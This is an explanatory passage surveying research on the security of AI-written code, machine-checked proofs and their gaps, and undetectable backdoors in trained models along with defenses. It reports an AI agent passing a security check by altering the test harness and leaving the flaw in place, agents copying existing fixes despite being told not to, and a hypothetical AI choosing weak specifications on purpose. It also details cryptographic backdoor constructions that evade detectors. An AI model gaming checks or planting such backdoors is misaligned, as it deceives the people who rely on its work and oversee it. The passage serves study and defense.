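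Adding security tests to training requires good tests, which are scarce. Maintainers who fix a vulnerability often write a test that checks for their particular fix, so it rejects other solutions that are just as safe. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write tests that check whether the attack succeeds. For example, if a program must keep strangers from opening a private page, it passes whether it refuses the request or redirects the visitor. On 347 tasks, the maintainers' tests wrongly rejected 16.7 percent of secure solutions, while the new tests rejected 2.8 percent. Both sets caught over 98 percent of vulnerable solutions.

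The researchers then trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using only those that passed both the functional and the security tests. Averaged over two evaluation sets, the share of Qwen3.5-4B's programs that worked rose by 19.7 percentage points, and the share that worked and were secure rose by 6.2 points. On the Python set, the share that worked and were secure rose from 2.1 to 5.9 percent.

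Most of that Python gain came from the model writing more programs that worked. Among working programs, the secure share rose only from about 16 to 21 percent. Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on solutions chosen by functional tests alone, so it is uncertain how much the security tests contributed. They also leave to future work the case the formula describes, in which these tests serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

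### Reminders and written requirements

Users can sometimes get safer code from a model by asking for it, without retraining. Wu and colleagues repeated their benchmark with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent. The same measure rose by 16.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, but only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of programs that worked, secure or not, changed by about three points at most. Three of the four models could evidently write safer code than they did by default, though even with the extra sentence most of their programs failed either the functional or the security tests. The request barely helped with information exposure, where the model has to identify which data to withhold.

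A similar reminder reduced copying in the experiment by Sun and colleagues but did not stop it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the similar code was secure, and 68 percent of the time when it was not. The common instruction to follow the project's existing structure and style widened the gap in secure-code rates between secure and insecure surroundings to 39–55 percentage points.

More specific instructions may work better. Dhuri gave five models 50 programming tasks from finance, healthcare and insurance, once as written and once after a 267-word list of requirements. One requirement was to keep user text separate from database commands, which would have prevented the flaw in the lookup page. Automatic checks found 148 defects without the list and 23 with it. Bandit, an independent security scanner, found 53 problems of medium or high severity without the list and 11 with it.

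Dhuri wrote the requirements, the tasks and the main checks himself, and did not test whether the programs worked. He also did not test whether an unrelated text of the same length would help, as it might by making the models more careful. Much of the improvement came from fewer defects in handling money, such as calculating amounts in a format that introduces rounding errors. In tasks about logins and access, defects fell from 19 to 8.

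### Passing a security test without removing the flaw

Security tests can also pass a patch that leaves the flaw in place. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to repair a memory error in a library. The only check was to replay an input known to trigger the error. The agent changed memory allocation in the program that fed test inputs to the library. The input no longer caused the failure, so the patch passed, but the library was as vulnerable as before.

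An agent can also pass the tests by looking up the existing solution. When Wang and colleagues gave agents access to the project history and the internet, the agents did this in 16 percent of 5,174 runs, although they had been told not to. A score obtained this way would overstate how securely the agent writes new code, which has no existing solution to find.

Zheng and colleagues restrict what the AI may change. Their system can only insert a check just before the dangerous memory access, so the patch cannot rewrite unrelated parts of the software. The check shuts the program down if the access would fall outside the permitted block. This is a temporary measure, since an attacker can still make the program stop.

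The payroll company could similarly let its lookup page reach the database only through a short list of approved commands, each with a slot for the surname, and have the database itself fill in the manager's branch. Nothing a manager typed could then become part of a command, no matter which model wrote the page or what that model's aims were. Someone at the company would still have to decide whether the approved commands should return salaries.

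## What machine-checked proofs of programs leave out

A machine-checked proof also covers the untested inputs that could trigger a backdoor or an injection flaw. Until recently such proofs were too expensive for most software, but AI systems now write them. Heavy testing of one of the first large examples, a compression library, has since found faults only in places the proof did not cover.

### A compression library proved by AI agents

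Lean is a programming language in which people can write both a program and proofs about it. Its proof kernel, which is a few thousand lines long, accepts or rejects every proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, de Moura's colleague at the nonprofit that develops Lean. With little human guidance, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing test suite, and Claude then proved theorems about it. According to AI Engineer (2026), the conversion took about a week and the proof was 32,000 lines long.

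The main theorem concerns a round trip. Write C for the compressor and D for the decompressor. For every file x smaller than 2^30 bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level l,

D(C(x, l)) = x

In words, compressing a file and then decompressing it always succeeds and returns the original.

The size limit is not part of the requirement that decompression should undo compression. De Moura explains that Claude needed some bound on the number of steps to complete the proof and picked one that was large enough. A company that compresses a two-gigabyte backup therefore gets no guarantee from this theorem. Slides from June 2026 (Lean, 2026) present a newer version without the fixed limit. The caller now sets a maximum output size, and the theorem guarantees the round trip for any file up to that size. A maximum is useful because a tiny malicious file can expand to fill a computer's memory,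 but the theorem does not guarantee that the decompressor stops when the output exceeds it.

### What the round-trip theorem leaves open

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation. lean-zip does compress files into zlib's format, but the evidence for that comes from the test suite and from other theorems about parts of the library.

The theorem also does not determine which compressed bytes the library produces. The format saves space by replacing repeated text with an instruction to copy earlier text. A compressor can store "payroll payroll" in full, or store "payroll " and then an instruction to go back eight characters and copy seven. Both versions decompress correctly, and a long file has a vast number of valid compressed versions, so the choice among them could encode a message.

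More seriously, the theorem covers the decompressor only on files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. Most compressed files a program opens come from elsewhere. A decompressor with a backdoor would satisfy the theorem if the backdoor were triggered by a sequence of bytes that the compressor never writes. Ruling this out requires a theorem that, on every possible input, the decompressor agrees with an independent definition of the format and rejects malformed files.

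The proof also leaves running time and memory use unconstrained, because the equation compares only results. This matters more when an AI has to write the proof, since slow programs can be easier to prove correct. *P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding an entry in a sorted list. Binary search halves the remaining range at each step, so a million entries take about 20 comparisons, but its proof has to keep track of the range. A scan from the first entry to the last has a much simpler proof but can take a million comparisons. In the paper's system, an AI planner notes any speed requirement and checks its own outline against it before writing the program. Lean then verifies only the result, so it would not catch a mistake by the planner about speed.

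Lean does close one gap left by the payroll specification. An ordinary Lean function can only compute a result from its inputs and cannot open a file or a network connection. If lean-zip's compressor is such a function, and the compiled program matches it, the compressor cannot send a copy of the payroll anywhere. But the part of the library that opens ZIP archives needs file access, and no theorem covers that part.

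### An attempt to break lean-zip

In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack the lean-zip library. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not treat the code as flawless and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib flaws, and used several tools that detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

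It did find two other faults, one of them in the archive reader. A ZIP archive records the size of each file it contains, and the reader tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that listed several exabytes of contents crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program checks the figure first.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and a 64-bit computer does this addition modulo 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, which overwrites whatever lies next in memory. When kirancodes published, the fault affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was pending.

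Nothing in the test contradicted the round-trip theorem, and both faults were outside its scope. Kirancodes considers the clean result for the verified code the more remarkable finding, but that result may be due more to the language than to the theorem. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, and the unproved archive reader had none of its own. The tools also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they would not normally have detected a file that decompressed to the wrong contents.

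### Requirements missing from the specification

The crash in the archive reader is easy to fix. Someone can write a theorem that the reader never reserves more memory than the archive justifies, then change the code until they can prove it. A missing requirement is harder to notice when the existing proof seems to cover exactly what people worry about.

WPA2 is the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved that nobody else learns the key and that each side can be sure whom it is talking to. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that lets an outsider read traffic even though both results still hold.

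The laptop starts using the key when it receives the third message. If its reply does not arrive, the router sends the third message again. The laptop then installs the same key again and sets its packet counter back to the beginning. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the reply. The encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the counter, so after the reset two packets m1 and m2 get the same stream k. Write ⊕ for combining two strings bit by bit, so that equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1. The attacker records both encrypted packets and combines them:

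(m1 ⊕ k) ⊕ (m2 ⊕ k) = m1 ⊕ m2

The stream cancels out, so anyone who can guess the first packet, which may be a standard greeting, can read the second. The key is still secret, as the researchers had proved, but their model did not include how a device installs it. A stronger specification closes this gap by requiring that no device ever encrypt two packets with the same key and counter. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for the repaired protocol, using a model that includes both key installation and counters.

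Sometimes the theorem itself shows what the proof leaves out. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes cryptographic code that shrinks a problem over several rounds. One function computes how much to shrink it in the next round. An AI prover proved that the function's result never exceeds either a fixed maximum or the amount of shrinking still to do. Both bounds are necessary, but a function that always returned zero would also satisfy them, and the procedure would then never make progress.

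### Statements that mean something else

A reader can also misunderstand a specification that contains every requirement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the second states the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's build tool accepts the file, and so does a separate program that rechecks finished proofs with the kernel. If the user asks Lean to print the theorem, it prints "1 + 0 = 0".

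The kernel's check is correct, because the kernel works with an internal form in which the operation is multiplication, and only the notation is misleading. Two lines are easy to inspect, but a producer that wrote thousands of lines of definitions for the payroll program could define "has the same records as" to mean "has the same number of records as". The final theorem would read exactly as the company wanted, but a program that replaced one employee with another could satisfy it.

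Rute proposes that the client write the statement separately, with its own definitions. A tool then compares the internal form of that statement with that of the statement the producer proved, and checks that the proof adds no assumptions. The Lean project now offers such a tool, called comparator. Rute acknowledges that this only works if the client's statement is correct.

### The trusted base under a proof

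A stronger theorem about lean-zip would not have prevented the overflow in the Lean runtime. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works, so it belongs to the trusted base, along with the compiler and the processor.

The best-known test of that boundary involved CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. They found more than 300 bugs across all the compilers. As kirancodes recalls, some were in CompCert's unverified front end but none were in its verified optimisation passes. The team spent about six processor-years looking for further errors in CompCert.

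One of CompCert's faults came from its description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler produced an invalid instruction for programs that needed a lot of temporary memory. The proof was valid for the processor as described. The next tool in the chain happened to reject the instruction, so the error did no harm.

AI-written compilers have the same weak points. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested Axon, a compiler that an AI agent wrote and proved in Lean under human supervision. Axon's parser, its code printer and its formal description of the processor remain unverified. To test the printer and the description, Rinard's system generates random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, runs each on both the description and a real machine, and compares the results.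 Across all of Rinard's tests, most random inputs at first exposed either a defect or an optimisation that the compiler's own checker rejected. After a small number of AI-written repairs, fresh random inputs exposed no problems. When a repair changed the processor description, the agent had to redo the proofs that relied on it.

Lean also lets a programmer tell the compiler to replace a function with a faster version, often in C++, that is supposed to do the same thing. The computer then runs the replacement instead of the function that the proofs are about. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss pointed out that Lean contains hundreds of these replacements, and that it can list the axioms behind a proof but not the replacements a program relies on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the company found a flaw in Lean's low-level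 code for cutting pieces out of text, and used it to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The flaw was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

People can shrink the trusted base as well as test it. SampCert, a verified library that protects privacy by adding random noise to statistics, uses its own small translator to produce the code that Amazon's cloud service runs. Its users have to trust that translator instead of the Lean compiler.

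### Side channels and pairs of runs

A side channel leaks information through the way a program runs, such as its timing, memory use or power consumption, rather than through its result. Suppose the payroll program compares a password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, so it satisfies any specification that covers only its answers. But a guess with a correct first character takes slightly longer to reject, so someone who can measure the delay can find the password one character at a time, as a fuzzer does with an unhashed trigger.

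de Moura describes an AI that rewrites a library for encrypted connections and leaves in a branch that depends on a secret key. Tests and reviewers are likely to miss it, while an attempt to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would fail and expose it. This is a hypothetical case, but such proofs do exist, and they use a different kind of specification from the ones above.

The specification is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that secret inputs have no effect on anything the public can observe. Write f(p, s) for everything an outsider can observe when the program runs on public input p and secret input s. The program satisfies noninterference if

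f(p, s1) = f(p, s2) for every p, s1 and s2

If f includes the running time, the condition covers timing leaks too.

Someone can confirm a property such as "the list is in order" for each run of a program separately, but checking whether the program's running time depends on a password requires comparing runs. If a rejected guess takes three milliseconds, for example, one has to know how long the same guess would have taken with a different password.

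No rule that checks runs one at a time can replace comparing them. Suppose the secret is one bit, which is 1 if Garcia gets a bonus. A program that always displays 0 is harmless, and so is one that always displays 1. A rule that accepts both programs has to allow all four combinations of secret and display. It therefore also accepts a program that displays the secret, because each of that program's two possible runs is allowed, even though the program reveals the whole secret.

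A proof can still use ordinary tools by placing two copies of the program side by side. Both copies get the same public input but different secrets, and the theorem is that their observable outputs always agree. Testers can make the same comparison, but only for the pairs of secrets they try.

Strict noninterference is too strong for many programs. A login page has to reveal whether a password was correct, and a payroll report may have to show the total of all salaries. The specification must then list the permitted disclosures, and a disclosure that someone wrongly lists will pass verification.

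The proof also depends on how much of the machine its model includes. The Spectre attack, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, showed this. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work before it knows. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched in the meantime can remain in its cache, where later access to that data is faster. An attacker can provoke a wrong guess that makes the processor briefly use secret data, then work out the data from access times. A proof that the program never reads outside its permitted memory remains true in a model without guessing, but it does not rule out this attack. Researchers have since defined versions of noninterference, the property that secrets do not affect what an attacker can observe, for models that include such guesses. Proofs of these properties apply to real processors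 only as far as the model matches them, and manufacturers do not publish every detail of their processors.

### When an AI writes the specification

So far the weak specifications have been honest mistakes. An AI that writes both a program and its specification could choose a weak specification on purpose, or come to favor weak ones because it is easier to prove that a program meets them.

A machine-checked proof can leave out the inputs that matter. A specification usually has a precondition P, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition Q, which relates inputs to outputs. The proof establishes that Q holds whenever P does, so if no input satisfies P, every program passes. *Beyond Type-checking* gives a hand-built example of a specification with this kind of flaw. In tests, its postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition rejected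 every input that the program needed to handle. The example shows that testing the postcondition alone cannot detect this mistake, but it does not show how often AI systems make it.

*Verus-SpecGym* measured how often current models write faithful specifications, using 581 tasks from the programming competition site Codeforces. The researchers turned each specification into a program and ran it on the official test cases and on inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's solutions. The competitors' inputs exposed faults that the official cases missed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of tasks, other leading models on 51.1 to 57.8 percent, and open models on 21.5 to 25.5 percent. The models often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program.

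Some of the faulty specifications accepted wrong outputs. In the researchers' example, a program must return the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that only requires the returned position to contain 20 also accepts the position of the last 20. When the researchers asked an AI to judge specifications by reading them, it missed 26 percent of the failures that their tests found.

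Scores were much lower in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had models write specifications for 164 short programming problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. An AI prover then tried to prove that each specification accepts the correct outputs. To find specifications that were too weak, the researchers made small changes to correct programs and collected ten wrong outputs per problem. If the prover could prove that a specification accepted one of these, the specification failed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest at 28.05 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 lowest at 1.22 percent.

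These scores probably understate how good the specifications were. Even when experts wrote specifications for the same problems, the best AI prover could confirm all the correct outputs for only 50 of the 164 (30.49 percent). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof may mean the prover was too weak. The test for weak specifications can err in the other direction. It didn't require a proof when the AI judged that a specification rejected a wrong output, so some weak specifications may have passed.

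A producer could deliberately write a weak specification that still rejects the wrong outputs such small changes produce, so it is safer if someone else writes the specification, or at least decides what it must contain. De Moura suggests using a slow program as the specification, one so simple that people can see it is correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. For the payroll, the simple program could also fix the order of employees with equal salaries, and for lean-zip it could fix the compressed bytes. This removes the producer's freedom over results, but running time and side channels still need their own specifications.

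### A false proof that two checkers accepted

In the same essay, de Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". That is true only if the checker works, and five months later someone showed that Lean's did not. Better specifications would not have helped, because the error was in the checker.

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance and that Lean's kernel accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported the kernel bug. The first fix came one hour after the report, according to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean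 kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers released a corrected version the same day.

The error involved data type definitions, which can include parameters that their contents never use. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped these parameters before checking them, so a producer could put an invalid expression there. Lean's normal input program does check them, so exploiting the bug required a file with code that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

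Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, also accepted Kumar's file when he used a version from a week earlier. Nanoda did check the unused parameters, but that version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the kind of invalid expression in the file. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the current version rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Release notes from Lean (2026) advise anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both checkers, and warn that the bug also worked against comparator.

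A second checker helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. A third program, lean4lean, had the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design. Further searching turned up more errors, and the notes for the next main version (Lean, 2026) list several other kernel bugs that could have let a false proof through, including one more that affected users of comparator. Later in August the developers fixed another kernel bug, and this time the false proof also passed the current version of nanoda. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have that bug, so running all three checkers would probably have caught the false proof.

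## Backdoors in trained models that no efficient test can find

A trained model is harder to check than a program because it is a long list of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model gives good answers. Usually nobody has a specification to prove it against, so buyers accept a model if it scores well on examples that the producer did not use in training.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has a secret key with which it can slightly alter any application so that the model approves it, perhaps by changing only the last digits of the amount requested. It sells this service to applicants. The bank's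 test measured the model's accuracy correctly but did not detect the backdoor.

Earlier researchers had shown that their backdoors escaped particular detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a reasonable time, including those nobody has invented yet, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

### What "undetectable" means

In the paper, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model h̃ and produces a key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input that the model classifies the opposite way. Let h be a model from honest training, and let T be a test that outputs 1 if it flags a backdoor. The advantage of T is

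|Pr[T outputs 1 on h̃] − Pr[T outputs 1 on h]|

Random guessing has an advantage of zero. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. The running time of an efficient test grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the length of the key. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n.

The definition has two main versions. With query access only, the tester can submit any inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. With full access, the tester also sees every weight. Both versions describe what happens as n grows, so neither gives a figure for a particular model and key.

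### A signature check inside a classifier

Like the XZ Utils backdoor, the first construction relies on digital signatures, which take a secret key to make but only a public key to check. The trainer treats each input as having three parts: most of the application (w), a single bit (y), and n bits with room for a signature (σ). The backdoored model works as follows, where an output of 1 means approval and −1 means refusal:

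h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get an application approved, the company sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. A signature usually takes a few hundred bits, which fit easily in a photograph but may not fit in a short loan form.

To prove that queries cannot reveal the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues show that any successful tester could be used to forge signatures:

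1. Suppose a tester with query access only can tell h̃ from h with a noticeable advantage.
2. The two models give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature. The tester's verdicts can therefore differ only if the tester at some point submits an input that has one. The probability of this is at least as large as the advantage.
3. A forger who has the original model and the public key can build h̃, because h̃ checks signatures but never makes any. The forger runs the tester's procedure on h̃ and checks every query for a valid signature.
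4. As soon as a query contains one, the forger has a forged signature. The forger therefore succeeds with a probability at least as large as the tester's advantage, and with little extra work.

No efficient test can detect the backdoor through queries unless signatures can be forged efficiently. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are hard to reverse, as cryptographic hashes are meant to be. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on that assumption.

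Reading the weights would not help anyone activate the backdoor, since they contain only the public key. A reader might still recognise the signature check and reject the model because its task does not require one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network with only four layers can check certain signatures, so the check might be hard to distinguish from the rest of a large model, but they do not prove that it would be.

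The bank cannot learn to use the backdoor by collecting altered applications, because each signature fits only one application. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's errors. The bank has no inputs with valid signatures, so small changes to the weights that check signatures typically don't affect the errors, and training doesn't change those weights.

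The paper also proves that a trainer can make any network immune to gradient descent. The trainer runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote, which no change to a single weight can alter. This would be easy to notice, because further training would have no effect.

### Random weights that hide a key

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who reads every weight. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The model turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into m features:

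φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

Each g_i is a list of d random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and b_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The product g_i · x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Training keeps these random numbers fixed and chooses only the weight w_i of each feature. The decision is the sign of w_1φ_1(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

A dishonest trainer picks a secret list s, then draws each g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which g_i · s is almost always very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Everything else follows the honest procedure. If g_i · s is 3.5, adding s to an application shifts the angle inside the cosine by three and a half turns. The half turn reverses the sign of the cosine, so φ_i(x + s) ≈ −φ_i(x). Every feature changes sign at once, which reverses the decision.

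Anyone who knows s can compute g_i · s and see the pattern. Without s, the numbers look random. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already shown that telling such distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points, and another is to find a full set of short steps between grid points in independent directions. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve both problems to within a polynomial factor. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

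The proof is again a reduction. To find out which distribution a set of lists came from, someone can use them as the g_i, complete the training honestly and give the model to a tester. If the tester can tell whether the model has a backdoor, its answer also identifies the distribution, which contradicts the assumption.

Because the company tampers only with the random numbers, it could even prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, coauthor Vinod Vaikuntanathan recalls a precedent from cryptography, Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to have a backdoor. The bank can prevent this tampering with the training by supplying the random numbers itself or generating them jointly with the company, and requiring proof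 that the training used them. That works if the bank only needs computing power, but if it hired the company for its expertise, the company also chooses the training procedure.

This theorem covers only models with a single hidden layer whose weights stay random. Most modern networks have many layers, all of them trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not show that a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive such training. They give a similar construction for one-layer networks of a more common type, based on a different hardness assumption. The Fourier construction also needs every input to lie clearly on one side of the decision boundary. Anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key.

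*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later raised a more serious problem, reporting that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the key holder in the Fourier construction. The paper credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation. The theorem about hiding still holds, but the key gives the company no special power, since a stranger could manipulate the same model at least as well.

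### Accuracy tests and robustness certificates

An accuracy test is an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must score about as well as one without a backdoor. Testing the model on more ordinary applications would not help the bank find the backdoor. The score is still a sound estimate of how the model performs on applications that nobody has deliberately altered.

Some buyers also want a certificate of robustness, which guarantees that no small change to an input can reverse the model's decision. A certifier that uses only queries and never certifies a backdoored model must also reject almost every model without a backdoor, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish backdoored models from the rest. This follows from the signature construction and holds for every training method.

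A certifier that reads the weights could refuse any model with parts it cannot analyse, such as a signature check, and still approve simpler models. The Fourier construction defeats this strategy for its own class of models, but that matters less if strangers can already manipulate those models, since even an honestly trained one should not be certified then.

The theorems show that a trainer can deliberately plant such a backdoor. They are not evidence that any AI system has done so, or that ordinary training would produce one by accident. However, an AI system that writes another model's training code and generates its random numbers would have all the access the constructions need.

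### Newer constructions

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a backdoor that gives its holder a provable advantage. It applies to networks with many layers if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. The remaining layers must never turn a small change in their input into a very large change in the output, or a large change into a very small one. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

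The trainer keeps a secret list z. Adding z to any input barely changes the model's output, even though it may change the input considerably. In the loan example, by contrast, a small change in the application reversed the decision. Someone could use z to get an altered image past a system that recognises similar images by their similar outputs.

Honest models of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, because the first layer compresses so many possible inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find pairs as close as those the dishonest trainer can produce. The trainer knows such pairs because it chose z first and the matrix afterwards. The model is dangerous mostly because of what the trainer knows, so studying the model reveals little.

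Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers (n) to 100 (m), this limit is roughly 0.1, small but not negligible. The lead that z gives the trainer over other efficient attackers grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

Two other extensions cover models closer to those in use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that undetectable backdoors can be planted in already trained image classifiers, with some loss of accuracy. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise added to its weights, so a buyer who has the original could still notice a difference. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to language models using program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that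 nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that such obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and that this construction requires even models without backdoors to contain obfuscated circuits.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a rule in the same way

An attacker who cannot tamper with the weights or random numbers may still be able to corrupt the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on training examples.

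If training installs the rule successfully, it has learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule approximately. If the rule is too hard to learn, both the attack and the defence fail. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both sides could learn a rule based on one secret position. When Kaneko used a rule whose recovery is a standard hard problem in cryptography, both attack and defence did no better than chance.

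The argument assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which may be the hardest part in practice. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and poisoned data can do other kinds of damage. Kaneko's result does not apply to the 2022 constructions because their trainer controls the weights or the random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

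*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove any backdoor from a model without first checking whether one exists. The paper compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs. The methods build on an idea from the 1980s for correcting programs that are right on most inputs.

Suppose a model should compute a function f on the numbers 0 to 999, with f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), where sums wrap around at 1,000. A buyer who does not trust the model's answer at a particular x can pick r at random and subtract the model's answer at r from its answer at x + r. Taken separately, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, each attempt therefore fails at most 2 percent of the time, no matter which inputs the attacker corrupted. A majority vote over 15 attempts fails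 less than once in a billion times.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the true relation between inputs and labels is close to a linear function or a polynomial. In these cases, their method cleans one prediction at a time. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, they can produce an entire clean model. The cleaned result is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor, so the attacker can barely influence it. The methods need only query access, and they make assumptions about the true relation rather than the model that the untrusted company delivered.

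Those assumptions are demanding. Nobody knows whether correct loan decisions are close to a polynomial, let alone a language model's correct answers. If the relation is very simple, the buyer might do better to train a new model, and the researchers accept that removal is useful only when it takes fewer resources than training. They present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

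The 2022 paper had already proposed adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the outputs. This can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the alteration that triggers it, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger alteration. The 2024 paper explains that a malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so that the average is wrong too. The self-correcting method avoids this by querying the model at points that individually look like ordinary inputs.

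### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender might not need to find the backdoor in advance if it can recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory, analysed this as a game. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set these rules:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class.
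2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which.

The best possible defence depends on how varied the class is. Its VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The rule "approve if income is at least t" has VC dimension 1, because no choice of t approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

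max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ stands for a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 100 and the functions differ on one input in a million, the defender fails roughly once in 10,000 games, up to that factor.

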